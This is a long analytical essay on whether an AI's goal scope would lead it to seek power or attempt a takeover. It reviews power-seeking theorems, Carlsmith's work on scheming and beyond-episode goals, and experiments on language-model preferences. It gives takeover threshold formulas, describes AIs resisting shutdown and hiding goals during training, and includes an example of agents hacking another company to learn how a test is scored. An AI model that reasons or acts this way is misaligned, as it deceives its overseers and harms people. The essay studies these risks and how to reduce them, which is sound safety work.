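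Measuring side effects is also difficult. One method penalizes an AI for changing how well agents could achieve a wide variety of other goals. An AI that killed everyone and left the rest of the world as it was might receive only a small penalty, because most of those goals would be no harder to achieve. If the penalty applies only to the AI's own power, the AI might avoid it by building another agent to do the work.

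Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, proposes more modestly that if nobody can make AI systems robustly safe, developers might still reduce the risk by building systems whose demand for resources is easy to satisfy. The example of the 32 paperclips suggests that a low demand is not quite enough, and that the AI should also have a slight reason to stop once it has met that demand.

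In 2016, Benson-Tilsen and Soares thought it was not yet clear how to design AI systems that reliably avoid these incentives. Thorstad argued in 2024 that anyone who predicts disaster has to explain why a variety of simple solutions would fail. His objection is fair for the checking AI, since almost any disincentive would stop it. It is less convincing for an AI with even one open-ended preference, because the solution then has to work even though the AI could gain an enormous amount by expanding.

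Developers could avoid some of these difficulties by giving an AI only short tasks, each with a deadline. The AI would then have little reason to acquire resources for the future, and people could check its work between tasks. How far the system expanded would depend on the orders people kept giving it. Some people will want things that take longer than a series of short tasks.

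## When does the scope of its goal make an AI try to take over?

A tiny benefit can justify sending probes into empty space if a launch takes almost no resources, but Bostrom assumes that the AI sending them is already a singleton. To become one, it has to seize power on Earth from people who can switch it off, retrain it or fight back, and if it loses, it may forfeit everything it would have gained by cooperating. A tiny benefit does not justify that risk, so whether the AI tries to take over depends on how much it stands to gain.

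### The lowest chance worth taking

Suppose an AI can either comply with what people want or try to take over. Let U(comply) be the value it expects from complying, U(win) the value of a successful takeover, and U(fail) the value of a failed one. If an attempt would succeed with probability p, it is worth making when:

p × U(win) + (1 − p) × U(fail) > U(comply)

Solving for p gives the lowest chance of success at which an attempt pays:

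p* = (U(comply) − U(fail)) / (U(win) − U(fail))

Suppose one unit of resources is the energy Earth receives from the Sun. An AI that complies gets one unit, and an AI that tries to take over and fails gets nothing. The Sun emits about 2.2 billion times as much energy as Earth receives, so winning the Solar System is worth 2.2 × 10^9 units. Winning 10^20 stars like the Sun, which is close to Bostrom's estimate of what fast probes could reach, is worth 2.2 × 10^29 units.

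An AI with an open-ended goal might value every unit of resources equally. A satiable AI might instead value x units at x/(x + 1). The first unit would then give it half the value it could ever get, and all the stars together would add almost all of the other half.

| What the AI values | U(comply) | U(win) | Lowest chance worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every unit equally, across 10^20 stars | 1 | 2.2 × 10^29 | About 5 × 10^-30 |
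| Every unit equally, but only in the Solar System | 1 | 2.2 × 10^9 | About 5 × 10^-10 |
| Mostly the first few units | 0.5 | Almost 1 | About 50% |

These cases are invented, but they show that how much an AI wants matters far more than whether its goal extends beyond the Solar System. Adding the other stars lowers the open-ended AI's threshold by a factor of 10^20, but this would hardly ever change its decision, because it would accept a one-in-a-million chance of success either way. The satiable AI would turn down a 40% chance, and adding the rest of the universe changes its threshold by less than a billionth.

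An AI could have reason to try to take over even if it cares about nothing beyond the Earth. Suppose it values only energy on this planet, with every watt counting equally, and that complying gets it a one-gigawatt data centre. The sunlight reaching the Earth carries about 1.7 × 10^17 watts, so trying to take all of it is worthwhile if the chance of success is above about one in 170 million.

Discounting the future is a weak safeguard too. Suppose complying brings one unit a year from now on, and winning brings the output of the whole Sun, but only after 1,000 years of construction. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the delay divides the value of the prize by about 22,000. The threshold is still about one in 100,000, although the same discount rate would stop the AI from crossing to Andromeda. A strict deadline is a much stronger safeguard, because an AI that cares only about the next hour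 has to win and use what it has won within that hour.

An AI with a low threshold may still wait for a better chance. The formula compares trying now with complying forever, but an AI may also be able to comply now and try later. If an open-ended AI has a one-in-a-million chance of success today and expects a one-in-ten chance next year, it should wait. It would hurry only if it expected its chances to get worse, for example because people were about to replace it.

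### Do most goals favour power?

The threshold depends on the AI's goal, and nobody knows what goals future AI systems will have. Several researchers have therefore asked what an agent would do if its goal could be almost anything.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent making one choice after another. The agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each, set by a reward function. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. When γ is 0, only the next state counts. When it is close to 1, the distant future counts almost as much as the present, and at exactly 1 the agent maximizes its long-run average reward. Turner and colleagues assume the agent follows an optimal policy, a way of choosing that earns it the most reward.

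They define the power of a state s as the value an agent could obtain from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

V is the value of the best policy that starts in s. The definition subtracts R(s), the reward for s, because the agent is already there and cannot change it. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. If the agent can choose between two states and stay in either, the power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

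Turner and colleagues' main claim is that seeking power is optimal for "most" reward functions. They define "most" more narrowly than a survey of possible goals would. They take any reward function and consider every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. An action beats an alternative for "most" reward functions if, whichever function they start with, at least as many shuffles favour the action as favour the alternative.

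Suppose an agent with γ = 1 can end up either shut down or in one of nine other permanent states, all with different rewards. If the rewards are shuffled among these ten states, shutdown gets the highest reward in a tenth of the shuffles, so the agent avoids it in the other nine-tenths. In the game Pac-Man, the player can reach thousands of long-run outcomes by staying alive and only one by dying immediately. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring system.

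Whether an agent prefers to keep its options open can depend on its discount factor, γ. When γ is 0 and all rewards come from the same random distribution, an agent choosing between a room with many options and a room with few is equally likely to prefer either. Turner and colleagues prove that keeping options open tends to be optimal at every discount factor, but only when one part of the environment contains an exact copy of the possibilities in another. Their result about shutdown covers many more environments but assumes that γ is 1. So the agents most clearly inclined to resist shutdown are those with a very long time horizon.

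Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They also describe an environment where seeking power is a detour, and a less powerful alternative is optimal for two-thirds of random reward functions. They point out that real reward functions are not random, because designers usually try to choose good ones.

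*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent always chooses optimally. It extends the argument to many decision procedures that someone could redirect toward different outcomes by changing their settings, including every procedure that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes.

None of this determines how much an agent would risk, because counting shuffles shows how often an agent would rather not be shut down, but not how strongly. An agent that values shutdown at 0.99 and its best alternative at 1 counts the same as one that values them at 0 and 1. But if a failed attempt to resist is worth 0, the first agent should resist only if it is at least 99% sure of success, while the second should resist whenever it has any chance.

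### An AI with random desires

Gallow also starts from ignorance, but he draws the AI's desires at random. Every complete history of the world gets a random value, with the same average for all of them, and learning the value of one history tells us nothing about the value of any other. The AI then chooses rationally. For any two options, it is equally likely to prefer either. When there are three or more, some options are more likely than others to come out on top, and Gallow finds three biases:

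- towards options that leave less to chance
- towards keeping its present desires
- towards options that lead to more choices later

The bias against chance arises because the value of an uncertain option is an average over many random numbers. That average tends to be middling, so it is less likely to be the highest. The effect is small in Gallow's illustration, where the AI picks the most predictable of three options about 38% of the time and the least predictable about 29%.

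The other two biases both arise because an AI is more likely to find its favorite outcome among several options than in a single one. Suppose an AI can either keep its desires and choose between two outcomes later, or adopt new desires that will certainly lead it to one particular outcome. Keeping its desires gives it the better of two random values instead of one, so it should keep them about two times in three. Or suppose it sees ten prizes, one per day, and can take only one. It takes the first day's prize only if it likes that prize more than the other nine, so it waits nine times out of ten.

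Gallow thinks that these biases give little support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. An outcome can be more likely than each alternative and still be unlikely. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to say either. It is also unclear whether the biases favour a takeover at all. People's response to an attempt would be hard to predict, so attempting one leaves a lot to chance. The AI might also face fewer choices in a world without people, because other agents keep forcing it to make decisions. Gallow's AI would not even reliably protect itself. It will often play a round of Russian roulette that leads to another choice rather than take a safe option that ends the game.

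His results are not very reassuring, however. He also proves that an AI with random desires and n options will choose any given one with a probability of at least 1/2^(n − 1). If it had only three options and one was a takeover, the probability of a takeover would be at least 25%. The bound becomes negligible when there are many options, as there would be in reality, but that is not evidence that the true probability is low.

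A commenter on an online draft of Gallow's paper objects that his models contain nothing like acquiring resources or improving technology. The commenter suggests a world described by 1,000 numbers. At each of a million steps, an AI can either edit the numbers slightly or develop technology that makes its later edits larger. The commenter expects that for most random goals, the best plan would start with getting the technology. Gallow replies that his theorems cover every decision, but that he doesn't know what would happen in this case, since plans that seek power are more numerous but also less predictable. The commenter answers that Gallow has compared complete plans, whereas instrumental convergence concerns first moves. Any two complete plans could each be equally likely to be the better one, even if nearly all the best plans begin by improving technology.

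The disagreement depends on whether similar histories have similar values. If each history's value is independent of the others, a million large edits are no better than a million small ones, because both give the AI the same number of possible histories to choose from. But an AI that likes a world with a million paperclips will probably also like a world with a million and one. In that case larger edits help, because they let the AI go further in whatever direction it prefers. Another commenter criticizes the independence assumption for this reason. Gallow's result therefore seems too weak to rule out a bias towards resources in realistic goals, though it shows that rationality alone does not produce one.

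### From useful to catastrophic

Power could be useful for almost any goal without being worth a war. Thorstad distinguishes three claims that writers on the subject often run together:

- Goal realization: some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: they would probably pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

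Thorstad argues that a prediction of catastrophe requires the claim about catastrophic pursuit, whereas much of the literature defends only goal realization.

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin finds a similar gap by asking what the alternative to extreme resources is. Almost any agent is more likely to achieve its goal with extreme resources than with none, but this is harmless unless those are its only options. Sharadin's example is Brett, who has a reason to cook and eat people rather than eat poison, almost whatever his goals are. That is no reason to avoid Brett, since he will rarely face that choice. An AI would be dangerous if it had a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than moderate ones, but many goals give it no such reason. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner store is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with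 a million.

Bostrom could answer that the million dollars might help a little, for instance by persuading the shopkeeper to reopen. If any increase in the chance of success counts as a reason, extreme resources are useful even for buying gum. Sharadin anticipates part of this in a footnote, saying that such reasons will probably be extremely weak. The takeover formula shows why reasons that weak would not justify a takeover. If complying gives an AI a 99.9% chance of getting its gum, and a failed takeover gives it none, a takeover must be at least 99.9% likely to succeed to be worth attempting.

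Thorstad has three objections to using the theorems of Turner and colleagues to bridge the gap. He calls the first "premise shifting". The theorems are about avoiding shutdown, which matters mainly if the AI is already doing something catastrophic that people want to stop. Power in their sense is also just the ability to achieve one's goals, which an AI might want for a harmless purpose such as saving the whales. But Thorstad acknowledges that resisting shutdown would itself be catastrophic if the AI could do so only by disempowering everyone who might switch it off.

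His objection about "threat durability" is more damaging. Suppose developers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave, where it might spend its time counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there, which would give developers an easy way to make AI systems safe. More plausibly, a sophisticated agent would see little difference between one kind of sheep-counting and another. In that case, the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent would prefer, and the original argument about shutdown also relies on counting states.

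Finally, Thorstad argues that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. An AI trained on reasonable data might be just as unlikely to end up with a shuffled version of its values. How unlikely depends on what training produces, which the theorems don't cover.

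Tarsney, who doubts that an AI's options can always be ranked by power, thinks instrumental convergence has more predictive value for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. This makes sense because an agent that controls almost everything can do almost anything its goal requires. Even then, an AI that is nearly certain to get what it wants by complying has little to gain from taking over.

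### One open-ended preference

The critics' examples are mostly goals that modest resources can satisfy. A defender of Bostrom's argument can accept that most of an AI's goals will be like this and reply that one open-ended goal is enough. Such a goal becomes more likely as training produces more varied goals. If an AI had 100 independent preferences, each with a 5% chance of being open-ended, there would be a more than 99% chance that at least one was.

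As with the AI that wanted 32 paperclips, the exception can be very weak. Take the satiable AI, whose threshold was about 50%, and give it a slight liking for resources in general, worth a billionth of a point per unit:

U(x) = x/(x + 1) + 10^-9 × x

When the AI complies and gets one unit, the extra preference accounts for about two billionths of its total value, so it would almost never affect the AI's ordinary choices. But it can change the takeover threshold enormously.

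| Scope of the extra preference | Lowest chance worth taking |
|---|---|
| No extra preference | About 50% |
| The Solar System only | About 16% |
| 10^20 stars | About 2 × 10^-21 |
| 10^20 stars, but it can never add more than 0.1 | About 45% |

Reach beyond the Solar System matters here, unlike in the earlier cases. The extra preference is too weak for one star to make much difference, but 10^20 stars make up for that weakness.

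Thorstad calls this kind of misalignment "rapid swamping", in which an AI values a goal so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm of disempowering people. A moral objection of fixed size would not prevent it. If the AI counted a takeover as a loss of 1,000 points, that loss would be trivial compared with the 2.2 × 10^20 points it could gain from the stars. The AI would need either a limit on how much value the goal can add or an objection that no gain can outweigh.

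This argument is a strong reply to anyone who thinks a mixture of goals makes an AI safe by default, but it is weaker as a prediction because the 5% figure is invented and preferences that come from the same training process may not be independent. If training tends to produce satiable preferences, all 100 of them might be satiable. Thorstad doubts that AI systems that understand human values well would develop goals that outweigh everything else, and he complains that the usual examples of misaligned goals come from very simple systems.

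### When complying is a bad option

Another reply does not require any open-ended preference. The satiable AI has a high threshold for attempting a takeover because it expects a good outcome if it complies. Without that expectation, even a very modest goal can justify a takeover.

If an AI wants only to finish one calculation and is 99% likely to finish while complying, it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 99%. But if people plan to switch it off tomorrow with the work half done, complying and failing at a takeover are both worth nothing to it, so p* is zero and any chance of winning is worth taking. Being switched off is no worse for this AI than for one that wants galaxies, because what each stands to lose is relative to its own goal.

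Rivals have a similar effect. Suppose the satiable AI thinks there is a 40% chance that another AI will take over and leave it with nothing. The expected value of complying falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and so does the AI's threshold. The AI might only want to stop the rival from taking its resources, not to gain the rival's, as in Bostrom's race for territory.

Treating an AI leniently after a failed takeover can make an attempt more attractive. If people let the satiable AI keep most of what it had, worth 0.4, it would risk only 0.1 by trying, and its threshold would fall from about 50% to about 17%. So treating AI systems well makes a takeover less attractive only if people treat them better for complying than for rebelling.

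A limited goal is neither necessary nor sufficient for an AI to comply. An AI with an open-ended goal will comply while it has no realistic chance of taking over, and an AI whose goal can be fully satisfied may rebel if it expects to lose everything. Still, people can do much more to reassure the second AI. If it wants to finish a calculation, they can let it, but they cannot give a paperclip maximizer as many paperclips as it could make by taking over.

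### Making a takeover a bad bet

Researchers have proposed two ways to use this difference. Developers could try to make AI systems risk-averse about resources, so that they prefer a small but certain amount to a gamble on a huge one. People could also offer to pay AI systems for cooperating, including those whose goals turn out to be misaligned.

An AI that is risk-averse about resources values each extra unit less than the one before. How much this protects against a takeover attempt depends on how quickly the value falls. The table keeps the earlier assumptions that the AI gets one unit if it complies and nothing if it tries to take over and fails.

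| Value of x units | Lowest chance worth taking, Solar System | Lowest chance worth taking, 10^20 stars |
|---|---|---|
| x | 5 × 10^-10 | 5 × 10^-30 |
| Square root of x | 2 × 10^-5 | 2 × 10^-15 |
| Natural logarithm of (1 + x) | 3% | 1% |
| x/(x + 1) | 50% | 50% |

An AI that values resources by their square root is risk-averse enough to refuse an even chance of tripling its resources if losing left it with nothing. Yet it would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning the Solar System. Even the logarithm, under which every tenfold increase eventually adds the same amount of value, gives a threshold of only a few per cent. A high threshold requires value to level off, and to do so at an amount that people can spare.

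Rewarding an AI for complying raises U(comply). If the AI values x units at x/(x + 1), increasing the reward from one unit to nine raises its threshold from 50% to 90%. Nobody can offer nine times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, but the unit could be much smaller. An AI that was half satisfied with one gigawatt would have a threshold of 90% if it received nine. But if an AI valued every unit equally, people would have to give it half of everything it could win to raise its threshold to 50%.

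The AI also has to believe the offer. If it thinks there is only an even chance that people will hand over the nine units, and expects nothing otherwise, its threshold falls from 90% to 45%. Suspicion would be reasonable, because an AI that has revealed its misalignment and given up its chance to rebel has little power to enforce the deal. People could make the promise more credible by rewarding smaller acts of cooperation first, or by creating institutions to hold resources on the AI's behalf. However, giving the AI control of computers as its reward may also raise the chance that a later takeover succeeds.

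Risk aversion and payment work best together, but both can fail if the AI has even a weak open-ended preference alongside its satiable ones. If that preference is worth a billionth of a point per unit and extends across 10^20 stars, paying the AI nine units instead of one raises its threshold for attempting a takeover only from about 2 × 10^-21 to about 4 × 10^-21. Developers who relied on such a deal would have to know that no such preference had survived training, even though it would have almost no effect on the AI's behavior before the AI had a chance to take over.

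## Do trained AI systems have goals of this scope?

Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing in their preferences line by line. Each system is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a procedure called gradient descent repeatedly makes small changes to these parameters to increase reward on the training tasks. Any goals the system may have are a by-product of this process. Nobody can find an open-ended preference by reading the code, so researchers have to reason about what training is likely to produce, or test the trained system.

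### How far ahead training can look

Training usually comes in episodes, such as a game of chess or a conversation, with a reward at the end. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, warns that this everyday notion can mislead, and defines an episode as the period after an action over which training directly pushes the AI to care about the consequences. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, no episode can last longer than six months, because later events cannot change the AI's parameters. An AI has a beyond-episode goal if it cares about what happens after the episode ends.

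In a 2020 experiment by David Krueger and colleagues, which Carlsmith describes, the everyday notion of an episode did not match the stricter one. Each day, a simple agent can take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. If each day really is a separate episode, the agent should take the point, and agents trained with one common method learned to do so. But some agents trained with another method, Q-learning, gave points to the next day's agent about 90% of the time, even though that method nominally ignores rewards from later days. Developers may therefore be encouraging an AI to look further ahead than they realize.

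Even so, no training episode comes close to covering the cosmic endowment. Light takes 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, so no training run can reward an AI for what it does there. Developers can reward an action for results they predict it will have later, such as higher long-term profits for a company, but the reward then depends on their prediction rather than the actual results. An AI that cares about other galaxies would have to get that goal from its instructions or by extending something it learned on a much smaller scale. A few humans have done something similar by planning for the next trillion years, although evolution has been running for only a few billion.

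### Three routes to a longer goal

Suppose developers reward an AI for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. Wanting coins for those ten minutes and wanting coins for ever may lead to exactly the same behaviour, in which case the reward cannot favour one goal over the other. Carlsmith describes three ways in which an AI might end up with the longer goal:

- It acquires the goal early, before it understands that it is in training.
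- It already understands its training, but its goals keep developing. An AI scientist might come to want to understand as much about the universe as it can.
- It acquires the goal because the goal improves its performance. An AI that cares about the distant future may behave well in training so that developers leave its goals alone and it can gain power later. This strategy, known as scheming, earns high rewards, so gradient descent might strengthen whatever goal leads to it.

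The third route bears most directly on scope. Goals that call for vast resources, such as maximizing something over all of space and time, probably lead to scheming more reliably than modest ones. On the third route, training would favour such a goal precisely because pursuing it takes enough resources to make scheming worthwhile, whereas on the other two an AI would have to acquire the goal for unrelated reasons.

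It is unclear whether gradient descent could extend an AI's goals far enough into the future to make scheming worthwhile, since it works through tiny changes that each have to improve the reward. Making an AI's curiosity reach slightly further ahead does not improve the reward if the new horizon is still too short to motivate scheming. Carlsmith compares this AI to a man who mostly wants to spend the near future with his family. It is hard to believe that a tiny adjustment to his brain would make him work for the benefit of people in the distant future. But intuitions about what small steps can achieve are unreliable, as when people wrongly thought that eyes could not evolve, and Carlsmith does not rule out that gradient descent could produce such long-term goals.

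One reason to expect long-range goals is that a time limit is an extra condition that an AI may never learn. An AI given five minutes to solve a maths problem might still care whether somebody solves it next week. It might also learn to work within 100 clicks or a certain number of words, but neither limit corresponds to a calendar date.

On the other hand, training penalizes an AI that neglects the present. If the AI spends its five minutes writing a letter that urges the world to solve the problem within a century, it loses the reward. Developers can also offer it a choice between some coins now and more coins after the episode, and penalize it for waiting. This works best before the AI understands the purpose of the choice, because afterwards an AI that wanted coins for ever might take the coins now to hide its goal.

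A beyond-episode goal can also be very small. If an AI trained in ten-minute episodes cares about tomorrow morning, it has one.

### Why goals might broaden

Ngo and colleagues expect AI systems to develop broadly-scoped goals, mostly because of how they generalize. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, learned from human feedback to follow instructions in English, and then also followed them in French. Models trained on short versions of a task can often solve longer versions. Humans generalize their goals too. We evolved to seek the approval of the people around us, and some of us now seek it from millions of strangers or from future generations.

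They also suggest that "follow instructions" may be simpler for a network to represent than "follow instructions up to a particular time step", and that developers may train AI systems directly on broad tasks, such as running large organizations. A more worrying possibility is that training repeatedly reinforces acquiring resources, because many real tasks require them, until the AI wants resources for their own sake.

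The French example is weaker evidence of unlimited goals than it looks. An AI that follows instructions in every language applies its goal in more situations, but the goal does not require it to accumulate anything, and it can stop when it has done what someone asked. A goal can cover many kinds of tasks without being long-term or large in scale. A learned preference for resources would have no natural stopping point, but Ngo and colleagues present it as a possibility and report no experiment in which it developed.

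In a note, they add Yudkowsky's argument that increasingly rational agents cannot keep their goals restricted, because such agents will keep making larger plans to raise the probability that they have succeeded. But a deadline removes that reason for making larger plans, as it did for the AI that wanted 32 paperclips, so rationality alone does not make a limited goal unlimited.

### Goals that carry their context with them

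In an online discussion, Ngo gave a reason to think that ordinary goals stay limited. Someone who wants to put a cup on a table has a particular cup and table in mind, and a normal range of ways to do it. If the only way turned out to require bringing about world peace first, they would give up, even without good values, because the goal never covered such a strange situation. Similarly, someone who orders a coffee could order ten to be surer of getting one, but their goal is to get a coffee, not to maximize the probability of having one.

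Bostrom's stories often begin with people giving an AI a goal, and Ngo thinks this skips the important part. Suppose developers reward an AI for solving maths problems, and it never has a chance to seize more computers during training. It could have learned to solve problems by any means available or to solve them by thinking, since the reward fits both. Ngo was unsure which an AI would learn by default, though the limited version seemed more natural to him for a task like managing one particular factory.

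*Two Tales of AI Takeover*, an essay about two well-known accounts of how a trained AI might turn against people, raises a similar doubt. Both accounts need an AI whose preferences extend beyond the episode and stay the same from one episode to the next. The essay accepts that AI systems will have goals that extend beyond the episode. For example, an assistant that has to get someone to a meeting next Thursday has a goal that outlasts the conversation. But in its next conversation it may be working on a scientific question and have no goal involving the meeting, because its goals come from its prompt (the instructions it receives) and not from its parameters.

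Defenders of the takeover accounts reply that an unrestricted goal is simpler than a restricted one, so training will tend to find it. According to the essay, this compares only the goals and leaves out what else each AI needs. An obedient AI has to understand what people ask for. A scheming AI has to understand that too, and it also needs a hidden goal and some way of judging when it can safely act on that goal, so it does not look simpler.

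Another argument is that an AI seems likely to end up with a long-term goal because a great many such goals would lead it to behave well in training. The essay borrows a parody of this argument from the researcher Quintin Pope. An image generator could draw any of countless llamas and then erase it before producing the picture the user wanted, but the number of possible llamas is no reason to expect that it does.

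Yudkowsky's best response, as the essay reconstructs it, is that an AI that behaves well across thousands of tasks must be choosing its actions by some stable standard, and that a stable standard amounts to a lasting goal. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* agrees about the standard but suggests that it could be something like "do the requested task, helpfully and honestly". That seems a fair description of an assistant. With such a standard, the scope of the AI's goals depends on the person using it. An AI told to make a company as profitable as possible, with no end date, has an open-ended goal for as long as those instructions stand.

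### Long tasks and long-range goals

How long a task an AI can complete is separate from how far ahead its goals reach. An AI might spend a month writing a program and not care what happens to the program afterwards, while another might run for one minute and care about the next century. Ngo and colleagues point out that the second AI could start new copies of itself that share its goal, much as people with centuries-long plans leave the work to later generations.

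An AI that can handle longer tasks does not necessarily have longer-range goals, but the way it learned to handle them could make such goals more likely. To train an AI on month-long projects, developers need either month-long episodes or rewards based on how they expect a project to turn out. Both encourage the AI to look further ahead, though a month is still far shorter than the cosmic timescales in Bostrom's argument.

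### Testing what language models prefer

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have consistent preferences at all. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They also swapped the order of the options, in case a model simply favoured the first. They then estimated an average utility μ and a variance σ² for each outcome, so that the probability of a model preferring x to y is:

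P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

Φ converts the gap between the two averages into a probability. No gap gives 50%, and a gap equal to the square root gives about 84%.

This formula fitted larger models better. The largest models had circular preferences (x over y, y over z and z over x) in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time.

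Consistent preferences can be either limited or unlimited in scope, however. An AI that cares only about getting a quart of milk within ten minutes has perfectly consistent preferences. Also, a model gives nothing up when it chooses between "A" and "B", and its choice may not match what it would do if it had to.

Other tests in the paper are more relevant to the argument about power. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios in which two starting situations have different probabilities of leading to a good or a bad result. Larger models increasingly rated the starting situations by where they were likely to lead, as an agent with instrumental goals would. The effect disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic. Models also showed a moderate preference for outcomes that would give an AI more power without coercion. Larger models tended to rate coercive power negatively,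 with some exceptions. They also rated changes to their own preferences less favorably, though the researchers stress that this does not show models actively resisting such changes. None of these tests can distinguish power that a model rates as valuable in itself from power that it rates as useful for something else, or show how much power would be enough.

Two results do concern quantity and time. When Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of lives, or the amount of well-being, in an outcome, the models' utilities often closely followed a logarithm:

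U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Under the assumptions used earlier, an AI that valued resources this way would try to take over if it had about a 1% chance of winning 10^20 stars. But the curves describe how models value people's lives and well-being, which may differ from how they value resources for themselves. A logarithm and a curve that eventually levels off can also look alike over the quantities tested but diverge enormously at larger ones.

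To measure discounting, the researchers offered each model $1,000 now or a different sum after a delay of between one month and five years. The larger the model, the better its choices fitted a hyperbolic curve, on which a sum x after a delay d is worth:

x / (1 + kd)

People also tend to discount this way. The number k sets how steep the curve is. The table compares a hyperbolic curve with k = 1 per year to an exponential curve that halves every year.

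| Delay | Weight on a hyperbolic curve | Weight on an exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 years | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 50 years | 0.02 | 9 × 10^-16 |
| 5 million years | 2 × 10^-7 | About 10^-1,505,000 |

A probe travelling at half the speed of light would take five million years to reach Andromeda. On the exponential discount curve, nothing it found there could matter. On the hyperbolic curve, 2 × 10^53 paperclips made there would be worth as much as 4 × 10^46 today, so a paperclip maximizer would send the probe. Mazeika and colleagues conclude from the hyperbolic fit that larger models place considerable weight on the future.

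That conclusion goes too far, because the shape of the curve does not determine its steepness. *LLM economicus?* (2024) reports that every model tested discounted money more steeply than people do, over delays of up to 50 years. How an AI values quantity also matters. If the AI in the table valued x paperclips at ln(1 + x), it would prefer a single paperclip today, worth 0.69, to the whole endowment in five million years, worth about 0.00002 after discounting.

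Using money is also a problem, because money is useful mainly for getting other things, and $1,000 now can earn interest. An AI that cared about the year five million exactly as much as today might still take the cash and invest it, so its choice would reveal almost nothing about its final goals. A test that stops at five years also can't support a prediction about a period a million times as long. The experiments cover only models available by early 2025, which are old by the standards of the field, and more capable systems may differ.

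### Serious harm from a narrow aim

Even if training tends to produce narrow goals, an AI with a narrow goal could do serious harm. For example, a group of AI agents taking a test of their hacking abilities might have the sole goal of finding out how the test is scored, and break into another company's computers to look for the answer.

The agents' aim extends only to the test, but the break-in harms people who have nothing to do with it. An investigator who knew only about the break-in could not tell how far the agents' final goals extended, because information about the scoring would be equally useful to an agent that cared only about this test and to one that wanted a high score for some later purpose.

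### Are AI systems single-minded?

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that predictions of inevitable disaster tacitly assume an AI that relentlessly pursues one narrow goal. He says Anthropic's researchers have found AI models to be psychologically much more complicated than that. He adds that people who do not build AI systems underestimate how often neat theories about those systems turn out to be wrong. Amodei has a commercial interest in the answer, but he still accepts a more moderate argument for the risk of power-seeking.

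One reply is that the character of today's models is irrelevant. Power is useful because of how the world works, and an AI that never seeks it in any form may be too weak to do what people want. Even if one company builds a capable AI that does not seek power, a competitor could build a stronger one that does.

An AI won't necessarily do something just because it would be useful, so the reply is too quick. A programming agent might understand that taking over the world would slightly raise its chances of finishing a program and still just write the code, because training shaped it to write code, not to maximize the probability that the code exists. The point about competitors is harder to answer, but it is about the AI systems people might choose to build, not the ones they have now.

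Carlsmith describes the same difference as one between "clean" and "messy" goal-directedness. A clean system's goal is separate from its general ability to pursue goals, so swapping the goal would redirect the whole system. A messy system runs on a mix of habits, impulses and rules of thumb, and it may be impossible to separate its goals from its skills. Humans are somewhere in between. He thinks one of the most likely ways the whole discussion of AI alignment could be misguided is by focusing too much on minds that resemble expected utility maximizers.

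Messiness could also make a scheming AI perform worse. Carlsmith imagines an animal rights advocate who takes a job on a factory farm to earn money for animal charities. He would probably do the job worse than someone who enjoyed it, because his compassion would keep getting in the way. An AI that works only as a means to some distant end might have a similar disadvantage, and training would then tend to select against it.

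An AI with messy motives could still have large goals. People have messy motives, and some have tried to conquer continents. But with 10^20 stars at stake, a very weak liking for resources would outweigh everything else only if the AI added up all its motives on one scale and acted on the total, which a messy AI might never do.

An AI system might come to care about the very distant future if it reflected on its motives and tried to make them consistent. Some people have come to care about it by thinking about what they really value. Carlsmith cautions against assuming that AI systems will do the same. He notes that many people never reflect so systematically, and that plenty of those who do still choose to focus on the short term.

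## What is lost if the AI's goals are limited, or if it spares Earth?

Training may produce AI systems that care only about one task or one planet, but those limited goals wouldn't cap how much people could lose. The loss also depends on how the AI treats humanity, and on whether we count only people now alive or the whole cosmic endowment.

| What the AI wants | What it does to people | Loss to people now alive | Loss by the cosmic standard |
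|---|---|---|---|
| Something local | Leaves them alone | Little or nothing | Little or nothing |
| Something local | Kills or permanently subdues them | Their lives or their freedom | The whole endowment |
| The reachable universe | Spares Earth | Control over their future, but perhaps not their lives | Almost the whole endowment |
| The reachable universe | Consumes Earth | Their lives | The whole endowment |

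### Local goals

An AI could be harmless if it wanted only a small supply of computing power, got it, and bothered nobody. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that escapes into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel. He points out that its developer would call it a failure and build another. The harmless case may therefore not last, and what people lose would then depend on the goals of later systems.

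An AI with equally small goals might instead kill everyone, like the one whose only goal was to finish a calculation. Humanity would then lose the whole endowment, even though the AI's goals involved none of it.

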